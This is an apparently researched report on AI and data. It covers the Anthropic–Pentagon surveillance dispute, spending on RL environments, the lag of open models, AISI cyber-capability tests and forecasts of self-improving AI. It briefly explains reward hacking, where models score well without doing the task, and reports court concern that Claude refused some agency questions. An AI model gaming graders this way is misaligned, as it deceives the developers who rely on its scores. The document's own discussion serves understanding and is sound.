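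The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied this, saying it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Department mainly objected to a supplier deciding which lawful uses the military could make of its software.

Amodei and Parnell may have meant different things by surveillance. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, while Amodei's main example was the analysis of purchased records, which he said was legal. If the Department didn't count that analysis as surveillance, it could sincerely deny any interest in surveillance and still want a contract that allowed the analysis. A leaked account gives this reading some support, saying that the Department was willing to compromise near the end if Anthropic allowed the collection or analysis of Americans'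 location, browsing and financial data from data brokers. *Perfectly Transparent*, a personal blog post by drew337494, reports the account second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what the Department asked for.

On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a "supply chain risk" and said military contractors could no longer do business with it. According to Amodei, the government had previously used that label only for US adversaries. The government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two separate laws. It did so because Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, according to an April order of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

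### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War on the day of Trump's order. The contract terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allow all lawful uses but rule out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The first version of the terms did not mention purchased data.

After criticism of the original deal, OpenAI announced an addition to it on 2 March. The Department agreed not to intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". It also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Axios reported in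 *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026).

On paper, the new clause covers the example Amodei had worried about most, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" limit what it prohibits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that agencies often rely on data about Americans that they bought or picked up incidentally. For example, an agency might buy worldwide location data to look for foreign spies, have a model read all of it, and describe what it learned about Americans as incidental.

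Critics also worried that the government could change what counts as lawful. One told Fortune that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Department from changing its policies later (*OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen it. OpenAI also runs the models on its own cloud systems, checks for forbidden uses with its own software, and involves staff with security clearances. These checks could matter more than the contract's wording, because outsiders cannot see whether the Department follows the contract.

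### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one of them in March and struck it down on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's evidence "slim". She found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and had given it no proper chance to respond. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she saw no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its models.

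The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as covering a supplier with no hostile intent. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation when lives depended on it.

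In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had still not announced a decision, and Morse thought the full court would probably hear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The same day, Emil Michael, the Department's head of research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the military was not using Claude for war activities (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

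Neither court was deciding whether the government may use AI to analyse Americans' purchased records. Lin's March order (2026), which first suspended the designation, made clear that the Department could move to another AI supplier. After the August ruling, EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) argued that the larger problem was Congress, which had passed no law to protect people's privacy here and had left companies to decide when to help with mass surveillance.

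The dispute shows how little one company's refusal can achieve. Anthropic could withhold Claude, but it didn't control the records, and a competitor signed a contract the day after Amodei's statement. An agency could also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, with no supplier to object. The dispute is poor evidence of what the Department planned, since the Department denies any plan for surveillance.

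### Surveillance before language models

One counterargument is that governments did plenty of harm with surveillance before they had language models. In 1989, East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of about 16 million. More recently, the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. According to an essay on the blog emptysqua.re, the US director of national intelligence, James Clapper, denied in a 2013 Senate hearing that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. He later defended his answer by citing a 1982 Defense Department manual, under which the government had "collected" data only once a human analyst read it.

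Under that definition, a language model could read everyone's messages and the government would not have "collected" any of them. The Department changed the definition in 2016 so that data counts as collected when an agency receives it. The old definition still shows how much protection people once expected from the shortage of analysts. According to the essay, a model's conclusions about someone could also stay in a file until an official decided to look, even if the model had classified the person as harmless.

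The reply is right about many kinds of record. Ordinary software can already search phone records for everyone who called a certain number, or toll records for every car that crossed a bridge on a certain night. Face recognition can follow someone from camera to camera. For these jobs, a government mainly needs the records, and a language model adds much less.

Messages, emails and forum posts are different because someone has to understand them. East Germany could read the letters of people it already suspected, but even its enormous staff could not study everything everyone wrote. Governments that already hold such text lacked a cheap and capable way to read it, which better models now provide. Reading was the binding constraint for these governments, while the blackmailer without a file is still limited by data.

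Data and algorithms are both still necessary, so removing the records would remove the ability. No model can read a message that the company has deleted, or an encrypted one if nobody can obtain the key. Laws on keeping and selling data therefore have a lasting effect that a contract with one AI developer lacks. These laws would do much less about the public posts that Lermen and colleagues used. If a phone company deletes its location records after a month, no model can use them to trace where a customer went last year, but the customer's old forum posts may still show which city they lived in.

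## What developers spend on data, and how cyber capability grew

Developers' purchases are indirect evidence of what limits their models. Developers get much of their pretraining text for free from the web, but for later stages of training they pay experts to write demonstrations and build RL environments, which are automatically scored tasks used to train models.

In January 2026, Barber and Denain published an account of this trade for Epoch AI, based on interviews with 18 people, some at AI developers and others at start-ups that sell environments. The sellers have an interest in making environments sound important, but a buyer and a seller gave similar prices for a task.

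### What the money buys

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A working copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A contract with one developer | six or seven figures a quarter |

A developer that wants to keep a task from its rivals pays four to five times as much.

Demonstrations are just as specific. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes job ads for people to convert old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

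Developers spend large sums on data, but much less than they spend on compute. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments within a year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* similarly puts the industry's annual spending at billions of dollars on outside data and tens of billions on compute.

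### How developers build a practice task

To make a model better at spreadsheets, engineers first build an environment, such as a working copy of Excel that the model can operate. Someone who knows spreadsheet work then writes tasks for it. Each task has a prompt, such as a request for a table of revenue by region, and a grader, which is a program that scores the result, for example by comparing the model's table with a correct one. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks.

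The builders then have to prevent reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the work. In a programming task, for example, a model might find the solution online or in a later version of the code that someone left accessible. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named reward hacking as a top concern, and one said that checking a task took "many many iterations".

Difficulty matters too. RL works by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task, so if every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing. Several interviewees therefore wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time. With a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

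1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%

With a success rate of 0.1%, it is only about 6%. The developer could use more compute to make many more attempts, or buy demonstrations that raise the model's initial success rate. So compute and expert data can partly replace each other here.

A task also becomes less useful as the model gets better at it. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones. They can still train other models to imitate the successful attempts. According to one founder, developers who are behind tend to prefer imitation because large-scale RL is difficult to run.

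### Whether a practice task is data

Patel describes RL as a way of generating synthetic data. The developer uses compute to find good solutions, then trains the model on them much as it would on web text. Developers also get RL tasks much as they get data, buying many of them from companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly examples labelled by people.

This arguably counts as an algorithm because the training procedure finds the solution without anyone supplying it, and a better procedure would get more from the same tasks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts improvements to both the tasks and the procedure as algorithmic progress, so its totals can't settle the question.

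To build the tasks, a developer mostly needs engineers and experts, though some company records help. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can use its users' data to build tasks, and that a company like Salesforce knows the odd cases in its own software better than anyone. These records are valuable because they show how people work, which fits the earlier argument about gaps in coverage. A developer has much less use for personal data, such as records of who the workers are or what they do at home.

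### What a budget can reveal

A developer that divides a fixed budget between compute and data to get the best possible model will move money from one to the other until the last dollar spent on each brings the same improvement. At that point, neither limits the model more per dollar, even if the developer spends far more on one than on the other.

The comparison looks different if we increase each input by the same percentage. An extra 1% of compute costs 1% of what the developer already spends on compute, and the same is true of data. Since each dollar brings the same improvement at the margin, it follows that

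(gain from 1% more compute) / (gain from 1% more data) = (spending on compute) / (spending on data)

With $19 billion for compute and $1 billion for data, 1% more compute would help 19 times as much as 1% more data.

That figure is only an illustration, because it combines two companies' budgets and treats planned spending as actual spending. It also depends on how we classify the spending. Transformer reports guesses that about 20% of compute goes to generating data. If we counted a fifth of the $19 billion as spending on data, compute would fall to $15.2 billion, data would rise to $4.8 billion, and the ratio would drop from 19 to about 3.

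A more serious problem is that the formula is valid only if developers can buy as much good data as they want at the current price. Barber and Denain's interviewees suggest that they can't. One founder said that finding experts wasn't very hard but that managing them and checking their work was. Another said that only the difficulty of making more tasks of the required quality kept the company from earning more. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that the supply of top security testers was limited. If good tasks are this scarce, an extra one could be worth far more to a developer than its price, and data could be the tightest limit even though developers spend little on it.

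Bad tasks also waste compute. Mechanize, another company that builds environments, estimates that developers use about $2,400 of compute to train on each task, so a useless task bought for $200 could waste twelve times its price in compute. If Anthropic spent the whole $1 billion on tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, it would get 500,000 to 5 million tasks, and training on them would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion.

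This may explain why people in the industry disagree about what has driven recent progress. In *RL environments and RL for science* (2026), Kourabi and the industry analyst Dylan Patel (not Dwarkesh Patel) attribute it to more compute for RL. Barber and Denain instead call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck. Both can be right if more compute is of little use without more tasks to train on. High spending shows that developers think expert data is worth buying, but not that data limits them more than anything else does.

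### How far behind open models are

Dwarkesh Patel instead bases his conclusion on how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi, scored 158.2.

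Several estimates also cover cyber attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI, its US government counterpart, tested one of them, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer result, from October 2026, for that model's successor, GLM-5.3.

| Test | Open model | Months behind |
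|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | average since January 2026 | 4 |
| General ability, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| Cyber, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| Cyber, short tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Cyber, simulated networks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 |
| Cyber, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

In AISI's internal tests of models from most of 2025, the gap in cyber ability was 6 to 10 months, so it had narrowed by June 2026. It may have widened again since then. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so a lag of 6–7 months puts it level with the leading models of early 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made a large jump in April. AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match that jump. But AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, which could also explain the difference.

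All of these figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower a model's score.

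### Patel's inference from the lag

Patel argues that the short lag shows that data drives progress. A rival can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but it can't get the model's training settings or the small improvements to its architecture this way. He reasons that if those were responsible for most of the progress, catching up would be harder than it is.

However, the ease of distillation doesn't show that the original model improved because of data, since a model's answers reflect everything that went into it. If a developer improved its model with a better optimiser and no new data, the model's answers would get better, and a rival who trained on them would get a better model without ever learning about the optimiser.

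Distillation may also explain only part of the catching up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, examines how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute stay so close behind them. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers. Ho reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, and that about 4 billion can be enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. He guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it.

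Ho's figures for R1 show that some abilities are easier to copy than others. The smallest model that learned from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97.3%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 33.8% against R1's 71.5%. He also notes that a model usually needs its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task.

Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and nobody has confirmed the claim.

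Training methods also spread, though not through the public interface. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers produced their own within months, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Methods also spread when researchers talk to one another and change employers. Ho doubts this helps followers much, because leaders can copy them in return. But this spread undermines Patel's assumption that training tricks stay with whoever invented them.

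Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks distillation gets too much attention. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), he writes that leading US developers pay enormous sums for new environments, and that followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. If Lambert is right, data could matter a great deal, as Patel concludes, even though Patel's argument from distillation fails.

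Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* adds release timing as an explanation, separate from data and algorithms. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic often spend months testing first. Comparing release dates therefore understates how far Z.ai is behind the US companies' internal models. Lambert thinks this is probably the largest single reason for the short lag. He also thinks Z.ai's models have a narrower range of abilities, and that the company cares slightly more about public test scores because they affect its share price.

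### Measuring cyber ability

Researchers can measure cyber ability more directly than most dangerous capabilities, because a computer can check whether an attack on a test system worked. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for all 32.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps, according to The Decoder. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could be chance. But the later version of Mythos Preview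 also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

AISI also estimates a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

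The test can no longer measure how much better the models have become. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models from different years. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

Models perform much better with more compute at the time of use. On the simulated networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and thought performance would probably keep improving beyond that. An attempt of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. For a task that takes an expert 20 hours, that price would deter few attackers.

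Success on these networks doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-defended company, because the networks have no staff watching for intruders and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics also point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and whose launch caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is a good reason to be cautious about predicting harm from test scores, but it is weak evidence that the models lack the ability.

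Later results are closer to real attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

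### Trained for, or a by-product of coding

Cyber capability might have grown because developers trained models for it, or because a model that is good at programming is also good at finding mistakes in programs. If it is a by-product of programming skill, developers can't prevent it just by leaving security tasks out of training.

GLM-5.3 provides the clearest public evidence. Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, states that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Yet GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploitation, which means turning a flaw into a working attack. Neither new pretraining text nor a new architecture can explain the gain. According to Interconnects, Z.ai credits more environments, more varied tasks and more compute for training on them. All three increased together, so the comparison can't separate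 the effect of the tasks from that of the compute.

Z.ai calls the ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Z.ai may still have trained for it deliberately, because deliberate training can work better than a developer expects. Axios says Chinese developers are fine-tuning their open models to be better at cyber tasks.

The evidence on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is less direct, since AISI tests finished models and can't see how they were trained. Using data published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, AISI calculates that the time horizon for general software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its figure of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. We would expect similar rates if cyber ability came from programming ability, but developers could also have trained hard for both. At least some leading developers buy security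 training. Trajectory Labs, for example, builds environments that teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. But this trains models in defence, and may do little for their ability to attack a network.

A developer could answer the question by training two copies of the same base model with equal compute, one on ordinary programming tasks and the other on a mixture that included security tasks. If the first copy did nearly as well as the second on AISI's networks, the ability would be mostly a by-product of learning to program.

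Either way, the ingredients are much the same: public code, practice tasks with automatic scores, and a lot of compute. In Interconnects, Lambert expects open models to stay close to the leaders in coding because the code on GitHub is public and automatic scoring works well.

Personal data played no evident part in the growth of cyber capability. A large store of emails wouldn't give a model more programs to practise on, and the Firefox attacks started from public fixes. Records about people could still help an attacker trick an employee into giving them access. AISI's simulated-network tests can't measure this, because each one begins after the attacker has access.

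## Forecasts: whether missing data would slow self-improving AI

AI systems already do part of AI developers' work, such as writing code and running experiments. If they take over the rest, each generation could help build a better one, and progress could speed up even without more chips. Forecasters disagree about whether a shortage of data would prevent this.

### How AI could speed up its own development

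In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, so an intelligence explosion would follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors explain that it might not, because research often gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and this can cancel the benefit of better researchers.

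They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. In their model, this requires

(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI ability) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. If the factors multiply to 0.8, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on toward zero. If they multiply to 1.2, each improvement leads to a larger one.

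A shortage of data would weaken the last factor, because a better algorithm does little for a model that has nothing to learn from. But the effect might be limited to some tasks. Cunningham's team distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. AI research could therefore accelerate while AI systems remained mediocre at medicine or management because they lacked data on those jobs.

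### Reed's argument

Many forecasts assume that broad abilities would soon follow. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, predicts that AI will far outperform the best humans at every mental task within a year of fully automating programming. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026), a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that this won't happen. He expects that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would get better at passing tests without getting much better at the tasks they are meant to represent. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

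Reed starts with the uneven abilities of today's models. A model can do well on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses, which suggests to him that models get good at what they practise. He cites Mechanize, which describes one engineer spending a week building an RL environment to fix one weakness in a leading model. Developers have trained models this way for well over a year, and Reed thinks developers would have better evidence by now if practice at one task made models good at many others.

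Reed says developers don't have the data a model would need to practise most kinds of work. The web contains plenty of advice about running a company or designing a drone, but few records of someone doing either. Programming is the main exception, because the code on the web is the work itself. He compares current training for most other tasks to teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, today's progress in AI programming would have required tens of billions of hours of human labour (ten billion hours is a year's work for about five million people).

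A more efficient learner wouldn't solve this, because a hundred times no data is still no data.

Reed also doubts that AI could simulate the missing experience, partly because the results would be hard to check. He points out that on SWE-bench, a programming test, software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders accepted. An AI practising management or politics in a data centre would have no customers or voters to reveal such mistakes.

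His other reason is that some information doesn't exist until people act. A company can't know how customers will respond to a new product before offering it to them, partly because the customers don't know either. Reed attributes this point to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets draw on knowledge no central planner could collect.

Reed argues that AI researchers would need to test methods on a wide range of real problems to find the best way for an AI to start work knowing little and learn quickly on the job. He still expects superintelligence, but thinks it will arrive through years of use in ordinary businesses.

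### Where real experience is cheap

Relevant data is rarely missing entirely, since a model trained on contracts and books about bargaining has already learned something about how to negotiate. Reed's claim applies best to tasks that depend on facts nobody has written down, such as how a particular factory deals with a faulty machine.

Real interaction can also be quick and cheap. About 56,000 conversations with paid volunteers were enough to train the reward model in Hackenburg's persuasion experiments. This supports Reed's view that practice with real people matters, but it suggests that developers can buy enough of it in weeks for some tasks. Other results take much longer to get, and Transformer points out that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

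Reed's exception for programming matters for dangerous capabilities because AI developers use their own models for programming and research, which gives them real feedback without outside customers. AI research and much cyber-attack work could therefore advance quickly inside a developer's data centre even if Reed is right about most other work. His argument applies better to another of his examples, killer drones the size of mosquitoes, because someone would have to build the drones and learn from their crashes.

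### Davidson's three phases

Davidson, who expects data shortages to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, divides future progress into three phases in his September essay for Forethought:

1. **Scaling.** Developers continue much as they do now until AI matches humans at AI research.
2. **Software intelligence explosion.** AI rapidly improves AI software inside data centres, while the amount of compute stays roughly constant.
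3. **Broad deployment.** AI learns thousands of particular jobs from data about those jobs.

The second phase begins when a company's AI systems alone could make about as much research progress as its human staff alone. Davidson thinks the two together could then supply about ten times as much research labour as the humans alone, because each would be good at things the other does badly. If labour accounts for half of research progress and compute for the other half, software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2). He estimates that overall AI progress would be about twice as fast.

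Davidson is much less confident about the first phase, before AI can do AI research. If RL continues to generalise poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the researchers' work. He accepts that this could significantly delay the automation of AI research. He and Reed therefore agree on more than their conclusions suggest, because Davidson is optimistic about speed only after this phase.

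Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much during the second phase, because a developer with a fixed amount of compute couldn't train on ever larger datasets, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. The explosion would depend on better software, which gets the same ability from less compute and data. But he accepts that much of what researchers have measured as better software may really be better data. If so, forecasts that extend the past trend depend on data continuing to improve too.

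### When human examples run out

So far, developers have mostly improved their data by finding or buying the best that humans can produce. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the quality of the best data that developers can easily get from people or from things people have made.

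Beyond the ceiling, AI would have to produce better examples than any human could. It could work out good answers slowly, and developers would then train the next model to reach such answers quickly. This uses scarce compute, but Davidson thinks it would work, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Experts already write tasks they can't solve but whose solutions they can check. He also notes that data in many fields is already close to the ceiling. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the ceiling probably has little effect.

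He calls the other main obstacle the paradigm tax. Current models understand the transformer well because they have trained on millions of articles, discussions and programs that explain or use it. If an AI invented a replacement, almost no training data about it would exist. An AI that matched human researchers on transformers might therefore fall behind them on its own invention.

The developer could have AI write millions of examples that use the new method. This would take compute, and models often learn less well from AI-written text than from human writing. Davidson expects this burden to disappear once AI learns new ideas as efficiently as people do.

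A reader of the Forethought newsletter raised a harder problem. Researchers need good judgement about which ideas are promising, and must keep updating it as the field changes. If this requires sample efficiency close to a human's, an accelerating explosion may be impossible until AI has it. But Davidson expects the explosion itself to produce highly sample-efficient AI. His essay suggests a partial answer, with humans doing the parts of research that have the least data until fairly late in the explosion.

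Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. He bases this on his overall judgement rather than on measurements of the two obstacles.

### Whether the handicap stays constant

He uses an example to argue that progress would still accelerate. Suppose that without data problems it would take four months to get from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI, then one month to reach superintelligence. If data problems made each step 50% longer, the steps would take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second would still be a quarter as long as the first.

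This works if the handicap is about the same at every step. Davidson argues in the Forethought footnotes that it would be, because no step above the human-quality ceiling can draw on better human examples. But good data could still be harder to produce far above the ceiling than just above it. Human experts may be able to check work slightly better than their own but not work far beyond it. Practice tasks could also get longer, since a model that has mastered week-long projects may need to practise on ones that take a year.

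A growing handicap matters most when the steps would otherwise shorten slowly. In Davidson's example, the handicap would have to grow more than fourfold between the two steps to cancel the acceleration. The table below uses made-up numbers for a case of slower acceleration, in which, without the handicap, each step would take 80% as long as the one before. All times are in months.

| Step | No handicap | Each step takes 1.5 times as long | Handicap starts at 1.5 and grows 30% per step |
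|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Total | 17.7 | 26.6 | 38.2 |

With the growing handicap, each step takes longer than the last, and the steps take more than twice as long in total as they would with no handicap. In this case, progress would slow down rather than speed up if the handicap grew by more than 25% per step.

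*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a more general version of this condition. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next, as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. Progress could pass this threshold before anyone noticed it speeding up, and it could also be fast for other reasons without passing the threshold.

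Waiting for real-world data might add a fixed delay to each step rather than lengthen it by a percentage. If each step needed two extra months, Davidson's steps of four months and one month would become six and three. Progress would still accelerate at first, but no step could take less than two months. The delay matters less for AI research, where developers can collect data in their own data centres, than for jobs that AI has to learn outside them.

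The handicap could also favour Davidson. Improving data may have become harder each year as developers approached the ceiling, and the past trend would then already include this growing difficulty. If the difficulty stopped growing once they passed the ceiling, progress would accelerate more than the trend suggests. Davidson thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely.

### Whether learning methods transfer to real work

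For the third phase, Davidson distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. AlphaZero's learning method produced strong networks for both chess and Go, even though a network trained only on chess can't play Go. The transformer was designed for text and also works for images, sound and robot control. He therefore expects that a highly sample-efficient method developed on digital tasks could also be used to train AI for jobs in the physical world.

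These examples show that a method can work in a new field, but they don't show that it will need little data there. AlphaZero needed millions of practice games for each game it learned, and transformers that recognise images train on huge numbers of pictures. A method could also need little data because it relies on a property of software, such as the same command always having the same effect, and that might not help it learn to care for patients.

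The human brain is a better example for Davidson. Evolution shaped it for survival on the savanna, yet it can learn string theory from a few textbooks. But our ancestors evolved in a messy physical and social world, which is the kind of experience Reed thinks AI needs. The brain is therefore evidence that a method developed in the real world can transfer to abstract problems, while Davidson needs evidence that a method developed on abstract problems can transfer to the real world.

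He reasonably replies that developers can test for transfer, which evolution couldn't do. They could develop a method on programming and mathematics, then see how well it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software, an awkward government computer system or a few real-world jobs. Developers have customers and offices, so Reed's picture of AI improving in isolation is too strict. But a few trials could miss rare failures. Transformer mentions a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that self-driving cars had taken decades to develop because safety and practical problems limited how quickly each version could learn.

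The method itself doesn't exist yet. Davidson sees four ways that AI might match human sample efficiency:

- better methods for training a model from scratch
- better learning from the context window, with the model keeping its notes as internal numbers instead of words
- training data that AI generates from a small number of real examples
- a new approach that replaces current neural networks

He is unsure whether training from scratch will ever become that efficient, but expects some combination of the four to succeed. Reed doubts that developers have made much progress on sample efficiency, and the measurements described earlier don't clearly show that they have.

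### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Even a very efficient learner would need some data about each job. Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras, which would give AI 300 years of experience within four months. One thousand people working for four months adds up to 333 years, so the figure is about right if a year means an ordinary working year with some time off. At 40 hours a week, 333 years comes to about 690,000 hours of recordings, or 79 years of continuous footage.

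None of the recordings would cover more than four months, so together they wouldn't be the same as watching one person work for 300 years. An AI could see a thousand engineers design parts of bridges but never see how those bridges held up ten years later. The method would suit call-centre work better, because an employee there usually finds out within minutes whether a customer is satisfied.

Current AI would also learn too little from this many hours. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that millions of hours of demonstrations have not taught robots complex, open-ended tasks, although a person can learn to control a robot arm remotely within hours. So the recordings would help only if the second phase had already produced a much better learner.

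Reed doubts that one round of recording would be enough. He told Transformer that even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera, described their work aloud and answered the AI's questions, it would take months to collect enough data to begin. He said the first attempt would fail, and developers would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. He thinks such delays could add several years. The dispute is partly about how many rounds would be needed, since six four-month rounds would take two years, not counting time to analyse the results.

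Covering the whole economy would also be a big project. The US government's classification lists 867 detailed occupations, so recording 1,000 people in each would take 867,000 volunteers. The cameras would record their colleagues, customers and patients too, creating a large store of personal data.

### Whether companies would share their records

Davidson's biggest uncertainty about the third phase is whether companies would refuse to share their data. A company's knowledge of its own work may be what keeps it ahead of its competitors, and those competitors could end up using an AI trained on that knowledge. AI companies currently attract business customers by promising not to train on the customers' data.

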